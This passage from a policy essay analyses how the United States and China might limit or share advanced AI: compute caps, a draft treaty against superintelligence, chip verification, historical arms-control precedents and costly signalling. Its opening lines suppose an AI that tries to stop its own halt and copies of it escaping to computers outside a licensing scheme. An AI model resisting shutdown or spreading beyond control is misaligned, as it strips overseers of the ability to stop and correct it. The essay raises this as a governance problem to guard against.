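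The halt would also have to work against an AI that tried to prevent it. Licenses that expire after a few days have an advantage over an off switch, because the hardware stops unless someone renews them. But they would not stop a copy of the AI that had already reached computers outside the licensing scheme.

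## Limits on computing power and capability against fear of dominance

Proof that the leading state's AI is safe does little to reassure a rival that fears dominance, because that rival fears an AI that reliably obeys Washington. Promises about how Washington would use such an AI face the commitment problem, since Washington could break them once the AI had made it more powerful. A limit on what the leading state can build avoids this problem by preventing the shift in power.

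In the worked example about preventive war, a limit that kept the rival's later chance of winning above about 0.32 would remove its reason to attack. The leading state might still be tempted to break the limit, but the rival would still have most of its strength and could respond.

Limits on computing power and capability reassure a rival that fears dominance only if it would have enough warning to respond to a violation. Arms control experts use the term "breakout" for leaving an agreement and reaching the forbidden capability before others can respond. If the leading state could break out, the rival would again be relying on a promise.

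### What a limit can cover

A cap on training runs limits the computation a developer may use to train one model. Neither state has to give up any chips, and developers can keep running the models they already have. The cap therefore only partly addresses a rival's fear of dominance, because a state with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model.

A cap on total compute closes this gap by limiting how many chips a state may hold or use. The leading state gives up more under such a cap, because the same chips also serve ordinary businesses and consumers. A cap on chip production doesn't affect existing chips, but it stops a state from stockpiling new ones before it quits an agreement.

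A cap on specific capabilities would most directly address what the rival fears. The two states might, for example, ban AI that can take over AI research or find missile submarines. But Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They would prefer to limit capabilities but settle for limiting computation because inspectors can measure it. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, notes that small AI systems may often be enough for narrow military purposes, so counting chips would not reveal them.

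### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They want to prevent loss of control, and they accept that the United States would lose its lead in AI under their agreement. A rival that fears dominance might want the agreement for that reason alone.

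The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body would do the daily work. The rules on training would depend on the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) that the computers perform.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing |
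| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

The limit is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it this low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods will make future models more capable at any given size.

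The agreement also covers chips, whose computing power it measures in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. States would have 120 days to register these clusters. They would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The 16-chip threshold fits the limits on training, because 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

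Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the Council could limit total production to prevent stockpiling.

The most unusual part is a ban on research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, and better AI chips. To enforce it, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

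Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery and industrial robots, could continue. The draft has no general ban on military AI, so the leading state could still develop narrow systems for guiding drones or tracking submarines. A rival worried about those systems would need a separate agreement.

A state accused of cheating would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the Council agreed unanimously. The United States and China could therefore each veto inspections of their own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries gather their own intelligence and forbidding them to interfere with each other's satellites and other surveillance.

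If sanctions failed, any member could sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb the data center. The other members would promise not to treat a measured attack of this kind as a provocation. This clause resembles MAIM written into a treaty, and Mazarr's objection to MAIM applies to it too. If he is right, China could not count on it to stop a determined American project.

A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or destroy its AI chips during that time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in past treaties. A government that had decided to race would probably ignore it. They suggest stronger options, including switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, and moving important data centers to third countries that could seize them.

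### Checking declared chips and finding hidden ones

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions. Did a state use its declared chips as it reported? Did that use follow the rules? Did the same chips do anything else? Does the state have undeclared chips? A cheating state needs to defeat only one of these checks, so it will choose the weakest.

To check a report about a training run, inspectors could pick random segments of the run, repeat them on chips they trust and see whether the results match. Power meters and other sensors could help them find undeclared work. If a data center secretly ran a second job, it would use more electricity than the declared job needed, or the declared job would run unusually slowly. Inspectors could also attach devices that sample the data passing between chips.

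Security features inside the chips could in principle record everything the chips do, but individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken such features in other products. If the features in today's chips proved unreliable, replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Hidden chips are a harder problem. Inspectors could track a random sample of chips from the factory until their destruction, and search satellite images for unexplained power lines or heat. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminum smelter, since smelters use about as much electricity as large data centers and could conceal one. They think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about sites with 1,000, each of which could reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in 12 days.

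Even an honest government may not know where all its chips are. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Beijing would have to find them before it could declare them, and Washington would have to decide whether an undeclared cluster was a violation or an oversight.

People may expose a secret project more reliably than sensors do. OpenAI credited 287 of its staff for work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for work on Gemini. In a group that large, someone might tell inspectors about a violation or contradict a colleague in an interview. But Baker and colleagues warn that a project that uses AI for research will need fewer people, so this check will weaken as AI improves.

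Baker and colleagues also designed their methods for a much easier task than the draft agreement sets. They want to detect work that uses thousands of chips for several months, while Scher and colleagues want to control clusters as small as 17 chips. Even for the easier task, Baker and colleagues judge that many of the technical methods still need to be built and tested.

### How large the compute gap is

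Limits on compute would affect the United States and China very differently because China starts so far behind. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images and public documents to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They found that it has roughly 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's Tennessee site, which is the largest in the world. They expect the Horinger site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

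Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. The 7 percent figure implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

Chip production shows a gap similar to the one between the two data centers, which do not represent their countries as a whole. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. One of the main causes is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

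China also uses chips it does not make. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article that cites the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese users rent computing power abroad equal to about 1 million H100s and projects that this will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. American export policy could change the balance even faster. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

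Negotiators would have to decide whether rented chips count toward the user's limit or the owner's. They might not even agree on the starting figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses only the hope that the American government has a credible secret estimate.

### Equal, proportional and catch-up caps

Suppose the leading state has 100 units of compute and the rival has 7, the same proportion as the two data centers. An agreement could set their limits in several ways.

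| Type of cap | Leading state's limit | Rival's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the rival's present level | 7 | 7 |
| Proportional, with both cut by half | 50 | 3.5 |
| Catch-up | 100 | 100, once it has built the chips |

An equal cap at 7 would immediately remove the leading state's advantage in compute. It would also require that state to shut down 93 percent of its chips, which it would probably not accept unless it was itself very afraid of losing control of AI. The draft agreement sets the same limit on training runs for every state but lets each state keep the chips it has. The United States could therefore run many more copies of permitted models, and it would have far more chips if the agreement collapsed.

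A proportional cap requires the leading state to give up much less. The rival stays just as far behind in relative terms, which can become a new grievance. But the rival gains something if the gap would otherwise have widened. A smaller American stock of chips would also take longer to produce a superintelligence, which helps a rival that could use the extra time to stop the project. A rival that could respond only by building its own system would gain much less from the delay, because the cap would slow its work too.

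Under a catch-up cap, the leading state gives up its future growth and keeps what it has. The rival may have to wait a long time for parity. If the Horinger site kept growing at the rate Epoch AI projects up to early 2028, it would take about six years to reach the present size of Colossus 2. The leading state could shorten the wait by selling the rival chips, but those sales would be hard to reverse.

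The type of cap affects how states might cheat when they declare their chips. If each state's limit depends on how many chips it already has, each has a reason to buy more before signing and to exaggerate its total. Inspectors can catch exaggeration by asking to see the chips. If the agreement instead requires a state to reduce its chips to a fixed number, that state has a reason to hide some, which is much harder to catch.

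Errors in verification also favor the larger state. If inspectors could account for 95 percent of the computing done at each site, the missing 5 percent would equal about 4,000 H100s at Horinger in China and about 58,000 at Colossus 2 in the United States. The unexplained computing at Colossus 2 would be almost three-quarters of Horinger's total. China would therefore need much more precise checks on American data centers than the United States would need on Chinese ones.

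### The Washington Naval Treaty

Governments have previously tried to prevent a shift in power by capping a weapon. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships, which the United States had the money and shipyards to win. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, these three countries, France and Italy agreed to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. They also agreed to limit new capital ships to 35,000 tons each and to build almost none for ten years.

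Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have. The treaty named the ships each power had to scrap, dozens in all, and the powers gave each other inventories of their fleets. They could count battleships without inspectors because each one took years to build in a shipyard that foreign observers could watch.

The treaty allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage. Japanese naval planners had wanted 70 percent, which they thought would be enough to defeat an American fleet that had crossed the Pacific. American codebreakers learned from Japan's telegrams that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent and told the American negotiators, who held out for that figure.

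Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it could not afford the race, and partly because the treaty also banned new fortifications and naval bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii. Without strong bases near Japan, the larger American fleet would have struggled to fight there. A rival might likewise accept a smaller share of compute if the leading state agreed not to fortify its data centers, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The rival could then still respond to a violation.

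The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies soon competed to build more of them, until another treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruiser fleets as well. AI developers could similarly put more computation into refining old models, so the draft agreement limits that separately.

Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in the 1930s Japan demanded the same limit as the United States and Britain. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. American intelligence underestimated the ship's size for years.

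The treaty halted the race in battleships for more than a decade, but it did not settle the conflict over Japan's ambitions in China, and Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 while the limits were still in force. The ratio served Japan better than its critics admitted, because the United States had an economy several times larger and could have outbuilt Japan by a much wider margin. Chinese leaders who agree with Somala and Bye that Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 might also see some value in a ratio. But Japan's experience suggests that they would want to renegotiate it as China grew stronger.

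### How a cap erodes

AI training methods improve much faster than warships did between the wars. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable systems every year. At that rate, a dangerous system that now needs 27 times as much computation as the cap permits would need 9 times as much after one year and 3 times as much after two, and would fit under the cap after three.

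More generally, if a system needs R times the cap and the requirement falls by a factor of a each year, the cap will stop the system for

log R ÷ log a

years. To keep the original protection, the cap would have to fall at the same rate. In three years, the ceiling in the draft agreement would drop from 10²⁴ operations to about 4 × 10²². The limit on unmonitored clusters would fall from 16 H100s to less than one. Inspectors would then have to keep track of individual chips and eventually of home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider unacceptable. They propose a ban on research mainly to avoid this outcome.

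The threefold rate is a historical average, and progress now appears to be faster. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before, which would turn a threefold yearly fall into a ninefold to 27-fold one.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Time until a system that needs 27 times the cap fits under it |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3 years |
| 9-fold | 18 months |
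| 27-fold | 1 year |

The faster rates of algorithmic progress may not last under an agreement, because a strict cap on total compute would leave researchers with fewer chips for experiments. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would slow algorithmic progress while compute grows, but one commenter thinks restricting compute instead could gain 15 to 30 years.

Sudden advances are more dangerous than steady ones because they give little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery would immediately reduce a 27-fold margin to less than 4-fold. At the historical rate, the cap would then last about 14 months instead of three years.

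Erosion also means equal caps do not guarantee equal capability. If the leading state has secretly found methods three times as efficient, its largest permitted model will be about a year ahead of the rival's.

### Breakout time and revising the cap

A rival also needs to know how quickly the leading state could build the forbidden system if it abandoned the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that building a superintelligence would take 10²⁸ operations. At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, Colossus 2 could perform them in about 100 days, while Horinger would need almost four years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after three years Colossus 2 would need less than four days.

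The rival has that long to detect the violation, decide what to do and act. A hundred days might be enough, but four days almost certainly would not. Halving the leading state's chips would double the time, and cutting them to Horinger's level would multiply it by 14. Japan, by contrast, gave notice in 1934 and did not have *Yamato* in service until December 1941.

Scher and colleagues considered a much safer arrangement in which states would dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they are optimistic that inspections and a credible threat of force would be enough. Their optimism is less reassuring to a rival that doubts it could use force against the leading state. Such a rival should ask for deep cuts in the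 number of chips, even if it has to accept a higher limit on training runs in return.

It should also examine how the agreement would revise its limits. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If American developers had the better algorithms, Washington could keep that advantage by refusing approval. A schedule that lowered the cap every year unless both governments agreed to stop would remove that option.

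Any schedule would depend on measuring how fast algorithms were improving. In the draft, the technical body would test models trained under the limits, but a developer could keep a secret breakthrough out of those models.

Baker and colleagues doubt that states can hold AI below a fixed level of capability indefinitely, because chips will become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. They suggest using the time that limits provide to prepare defenses. A rival that fears dominance could use that time to take the nuclear precautions Fearon describes and build up its own AI industry as far as the agreement allows.

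## Sharing the benefits of advanced AI

A leading state that refuses to limit its AI can instead offer its rival money, AI services, technology or part ownership, while keeping its chips and training larger models. A rival that expects to gain from the leading state's success has less reason to sabotage it, provided the rival believes the sharing will continue once the leading state no longer needs its goodwill.

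*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three things a state can share: the resources that go into AI (chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods), access to finished systems, or the money those systems earn. The study mostly discusses poorer countries, which might want faster growth or more control over the technology they use, but it also considers states that share out of self-interest. If the United States gained an extremely dominant position, it might offer its competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that it would preserve their basic economic and security interests. Dennis and colleagues expect this to be politically harder and riskier than sharing with other countries.

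Sharing could also calm a race before anyone wins it, because a state that expects to do reasonably well even if it loses has less reason to take risks to win. However, Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology makes the race worse, because a lagging state that receives the technology moves closer to the leader and joins a race it would otherwise have considered hopeless.

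### What the leading state could take back

A rival that fears dominance should ask of each benefit whether the leading state could withdraw it after becoming dominant.

| What the rival receives | What a dominant leading state could do | What the rival would still have |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly share of profits | Stop paying | Money it has already received and keeps out of the leading state's reach |
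| Access to AI services | Cut the connection | Whatever it has already made with them |
| Chips | Stop selling new ones | Its existing chips, until they wear out or fall behind |
| Model weights | Nothing, short of force or sabotage | A working model that gradually becomes outdated |
| Knowledge of training methods | Nothing | The ability to build its own models |
| Shares and votes in a joint project | Seize the project, if it is on the leading state's territory | Any copies and equipment it holds at home |

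A promise to share future profits is the easiest to break. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 percent of their national income on foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded that target in 2023. They also discuss the Windfall Clause, a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. OpenAI began with a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a nonprofit. It removed the cap in 2025, when its investors had far more to gain.

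Money paid in advance is safer for the rival only if the rival keeps it where the leading state can't reach it. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion that Russia's central bank held abroad.

A rival that loses access to AI services can end up worse off than if it had never had them. A country whose hospitals and factories depended on American AI would suffer badly if Washington cut it off. Dennis and colleagues warn that a state that relies on promised benefits may become more vulnerable when they stop. China currently has little access to lose. In January 2025, none of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic officially offered their main AI systems there.

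Chips are harder to take back because they sit in the rival's data centers. The leading state could build in controls that restrict what the chips do, but the more control it kept, the more the chips would resemble a service it could switch off.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A state that hands them over can't take them back, but the model they encode doesn't improve after that. At the historical rate of algorithmic progress, the leading state could train an equally good model two years later with a ninth of the computation. The rival would also need enough chips to run many copies of its model.

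Knowledge of training methods stays useful longer, because the rival can use it to build later models. Sharing it would reassure the rival most, especially if chips were included, but it would also be riskiest for the leading state, because the rival could use it to catch up or pull ahead. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, which is also when the rival most needs reassurance.

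A country gives up little by sharing some benefits, because it gains too. The United States gives other governments, including China's, data on the positions of satellites, since a collision could endanger its own. Sharing AI that detects epidemics or protects computers from attack might also help the giver. China would probably welcome such help, but it would not keep China strong enough to resist the United States.

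### Joint ownership and votes

The leading state could make the rival a co-owner of an AI project instead of sharing what it builds itself. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a project that many countries would create by treaty. States that would otherwise be left behind could influence the project and receive part of the benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a similar body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, and suggests that it might reduce instability by giving states a legitimate way to obtain powerful AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, treats joint laboratories as one incentive for states to sign a safety agreement.

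A co-owner's influence depends on the voting rules. In Intelsat, the satellite network that the United States and other countries founded in 1964, members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American company Comsat began with 61 percent of the votes. On important matters, Comsat also needed the support of other members holding at least 12.5 percent. The United States could therefore block any decision but could not make the most important ones alone. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes. The Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik, and did not join Intelsat until 1991.

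A rival would have doubts about a minority share in a joint AI project, because even with 49 percent of the votes it could lose every decision made by simple majority. It would do better with a smaller share and a veto over a few decisions, such as whether to use the AI for military purposes or change how the owners divide the benefits. The veto would let it block those decisions, but would not entitle it to a copy of the model if the project broke up.

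Votes also mean little if the other owner can seize the computers. If the project's data centers were in Virginia, the American government could take them over and ignore the rules. Governments on both sides are willing to undo ownership arrangements. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Nathan Goes to China #3* recounts how Beijing unwound the American company Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus, a deal worth about $2 billion, in 2026.

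The rival could protect itself by insisting that half the computers and an up-to-date copy of the model weights stay on its territory. If the leading state withdrew, the rival would still have a working system. But this demand would be hard to reconcile with tight security. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* recommends background checks on researchers and safeguards to keep sensitive work under control. A second site in a rival country would give spies and thieves another target.

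### Reagan's offer to share missile defenses

The United States has already offered to share a technology that a rival feared. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a program to research defenses against ballistic missiles. Soviet leaders worried that a country with a working missile defense could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. Reagan offered to share the system, but Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

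The two leaders discussed it again at Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. On the first afternoon, according to the U.S. Department of State's record, Reagan said that the United States was not developing SDI to attack the Soviet Union or to protect itself after striking first. To remove any doubt, he proposed a treaty that would eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles. He added that the United States was "even prepared to share the benefits of strategic defense" and would commit to doing so by treaty.

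Reagan also appealed to his country's past conduct. He said that after the Second World War only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it had offered to place them under international control. "We could have dictated to the whole world but we didn't," he said. This precedent was less reassuring than he made it sound, because under the American plan of 1946 the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

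At the end of the session, Reagan suggested that each country go ahead with its own solution. If the Soviet one turned out better, Moscow could share it with Washington. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union "oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery, even milk factories". If it gave away the products of high technology, that "would be a second American Revolution and it would not happen". Reagan said he would give up the project if he thought the United States would not share its benefits. Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

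The next morning Reagan offered a better reason to believe him. According to the U.S. Department of State's record, he said the United States would share its research "out of our own self-interest", because the technology would threaten no one if everyone had it. Gorbachev instead asked both countries to promise to stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses, for ten years. During that time, they would test space-based defenses only in laboratories.

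In the final session, Reagan repeated that the Soviet Union could have the defenses if it wanted them. He accepted the ten years, but his last proposal omitted the restriction to laboratories and allowed either country to deploy defenses afterwards. Gorbachev asked whether the Americans had left out the laboratories on purpose, and Reagan said they had, according to the U.S. Department of State. The two men came close to a plan to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years, but the summit ended without an agreement, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *President Reagan Discusses His Meetings With Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland*.

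Gorbachev had good reason to prefer the restriction. It would have applied at once, while he still had thousands of missiles, and a breach would have freed him to stop dismantling them. The United States would have had to keep its promise to share only years later, when it had a shield and the Soviet Union had destroyed its missiles. As Reagan told Gorbachev, he would be a very old man in ten years, so his successors would have had to keep the promise.

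### Present conduct as evidence

Gorbachev's remark about milk factories implies that a state unwilling to sell ordinary machinery to a rival that can still hurt it probably won't give that rival its most valuable technology once the danger has passed.

A simple calculation shows how much present American conduct might matter. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20 percent chance that the United States would share the gains from superintelligence. Suppose they also think an American government that would share the gains is 90 percent likely to sell China useful technology today, while one that wouldn't is 30 percent likely to. If the United States refuses to sell, their estimate should fall from 20 percent to about 3 percent. If it does sell, their estimate should rise only to about 43 percent, because a government with no intention of sharing might still sell technology for profit.

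The argument has the same weakness it had in 1986. Selling machinery to the Soviet Union would have strengthened a country that had missiles aimed at the United States. Reagan proposed to share the shield only as both countries got rid of their missiles, when sharing would have been less dangerous. An American government that felt secure after building superintelligence might similarly share more than it would during the race. But the rival can't find out whether it will until it is too late to respond, so it can only judge by how the leading state behaves now, when sharing is more dangerous.

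### Chips for safety

Chip export rules are one part of American conduct that China can observe. Under a "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures. The deal would give China chips it could keep and give the United States some protection against an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that Washington should reject any such deal. He wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace just before Trump visited Beijing in May. At the two governments' first talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the export controls lifted. The talks achieved little. Singer thinks a grand bargain to relax the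 whole AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable.

Singer proposes narrow talks about extreme risks instead, starting with how to test models for them. The two countries could discuss how to organize teams that try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the methods that get models to disclose sensitive data. He is more hopeful now than he was about 2024 because China has begun to take these risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, has developed its own tests for them, and an Anthropic cofounder said its results were similar to his company's.

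If Singer is right that managing extreme risks is in both countries' interest, the United States should not have to give China chips in exchange for its cooperation. The deal would also favor China, which could abandon its safety commitments and keep the chips.

The Cognitive Revolution's host argues for easing the chip controls, mainly in exchange for technology. The United States would supply chips, and perhaps some knowledge of how to make them, in return for Chinese expertise in solar energy, batteries and robotics. He thinks the controls can extend the American lead only briefly, and that Chinese leaders see them as an attempt to keep their country down. He worries most that the two countries will develop such different kinds of AI that neither can judge what the other's systems can do. He also hopes for research computers that both countries control. Anthropic sponsors the podcast,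 and he openly disagrees with the company's support for denying China chips.

He makes an exception for people who are very confident that superintelligence will come soon and that their own side will handle it well. For them, even a brief lead might matter more than good relations. Since November, when the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, it has become easier to defend the belief that superintelligence will come soon, but not the belief that one's own side will handle it well.

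A deal in which the United States supplied chips in return for Chinese safety commitments would slightly ease China's fear of American dominance and would also ease America's fear of a Chinese accident. Unless the United States also made safety commitments, the deal would not ease any Chinese fear that American companies will lose control of their AI.

### What happened to the chips

The United States has already approved large sales without such a deal. In November 2026, a House of Representatives committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved export licenses for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. The records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If each chip were as powerful as an H100, together they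 would have almost three-quarters of Colossus 2's computing power.

Officials in Washington disagree about selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. A committee report highlighted four Chinese companies, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

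In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing was also restricting imports. By August it had begun to let ByteDance and Tencent bring in H200s, but only case by case. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licenses were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

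Beijing's caution suggests that it also considers what Washington could withdraw. Chinese companies that relied on Nvidia would have less reason to buy from Huawei, and a later American president could stop Nvidia's sales to China. China might then have neither enough American chips nor a strong chip industry of its own. But Chinese companies do need more chips. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a shortage appears to have led the maker of the Chinese model Kimi K3 to temporarily stop accepting new paying customers.

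Chips are a weaker bargaining tool than many Americans assume. If China will accept only a limited number, the United States can't expect large safety commitments in return. Knowledge of how to make advanced chips might be worth more to Beijing, because a change in American policy could not take it away, but Washington would find it much harder to give.

### Whether wealth can replace power

Even a rival that received every payment might regret accepting the money, because a rich country that can't defend itself may lose both its wealth and its independence. In 1990 Kuwait was one of the richest countries in the world for its size, and Iraq overran it in about two days.

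Suppose superintelligence makes the world economy ten times as large. The leading state's share rises from 25 to 80 percent, while the rival's falls from 20 to 5 percent. The rival is now two and a half times as rich as before, but its economy has gone from 80 percent of the size of the leading state's to about 6 percent. Its citizens could live very well for as long as the leading state allowed it, but a government that cares mainly about its independence would see this as a defeat.

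A much larger share might change the rival's mind, because a state can turn wealth into power. To keep the rival's economy at half the size of its own, the leading state would have to give the rival about 23 percent of the world's output, or nearly 30 percent of what the leading state itself produced. That would let the rival protect its nuclear forces and build its own advanced AI. It might then be able to enforce its claim to the 22 percent of later prizes that it needed in the worked example about preventive war.

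Yearly payments would not be enough, since the leading state could stop them before the rival had built anything. The rival would need power stations, chip factories and model weights on its own territory while it could still retaliate against a broken promise. The leading state would therefore have to give up the prospect of dominance and accept the danger of spreading powerful AI to another country, though it would still have an economy twice the size of the rival's.

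## Signals and guarantees that power would not be used against the rival

A leading state that will neither limit its AI nor make its rival strong enough to resist it can offer only restraint, a promise not to use its power to destroy or subjugate the rival. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise believable. Under their narrow definition of restraint, the United States could still outgrow its rivals, compete with them and defend its allies, but it would not threaten any country's survival, even if its AI made that easy.

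In the hardest case considered, the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and will want to use it to trample the rival.

### Shrinking penalties and changing aims

One of the two obstacles Patell and Guest see to a credible promise is the power shift problem, which makes penalties shrink relative to the economy. If the United States agreed to forfeit $1 trillion for breaking its promise, the penalty would be roughly 3 percent of its current annual output, but only 0.3 percent if AI made the economy ten times as large. The gains from dominating other countries could be far greater than the penalty.

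The other obstacle is the "type shift problem". A state's aims can change because new people take office or because the people in office change their minds. An American president who sincerely opposed domination could lose the next election, or could come to want it once it was within reach. Nobody has held that much power before, so a rival can't learn much from how officials have behaved with less.

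A long record of kept promises has the same weakness. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post about bargaining between AI systems, points out that when the stakes rise over time, most bargainers prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later.

### A game with a hidden motive

Patell and Guest adapt a model that Fearon built to study threats. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival does not know which. The game has three steps:

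1. The leading state sends a signal, such as a pledge or a payment, and chooses how costly to make it.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game.
3. If the rival has held back, the leading state gains a decisive strategic advantage and decides whether to use it against the rival.

The original solution uses symbols, but numbers make the game easier to follow. Suppose war gives each side a payoff of -30. If the leading state gains its advantage and never uses it against the rival, both sides get 0. If it dominates the rival, the rival gets -300, while the leading state gets 100 if it is aggressive and 0 if it is restrained.

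Without a useful signal, the rival has to rely on its own estimate of the leading state's motives. Its expected loss is 300 times the chance of domination if it waits and 30 if it attacks. It will therefore wait only if it thinks the chance of domination is 10 percent or less.

### Four kinds of cost

A signal can reassure a rival if an aggressive state would not send it, or if sending it changes what an aggressive state later wants to do. Both effects depend on the signal's cost. Fearon (1997) described two kinds of cost, and Kai Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) added two more. The four kinds differ in when a state incurs the cost and in whether the final cost depends on what it does later.

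| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on what it does later? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | Damage to its reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk | Now | No | Money spent on mobilizing troops |
| Installment | Later | No | The upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | A deposit held by another country |

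In this game, a sunk cost can't show that the leading state is restrained, even though the state gives up something real, because an aggressive state would accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would. A restrained state benefits from being believed only by avoiding a war in which it would lose 30, so it will give up as much as 30. An aggressive state avoids the same war and also gets to dominate the rival, so it will give up as much as 130. Giving up 50 would even be a bad sign, because only an aggressive state would find it worthwhile.

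Installment costs fail for the same reason. The leading state incurs them whether or not it keeps its promise, so they give the state no reason to keep it.

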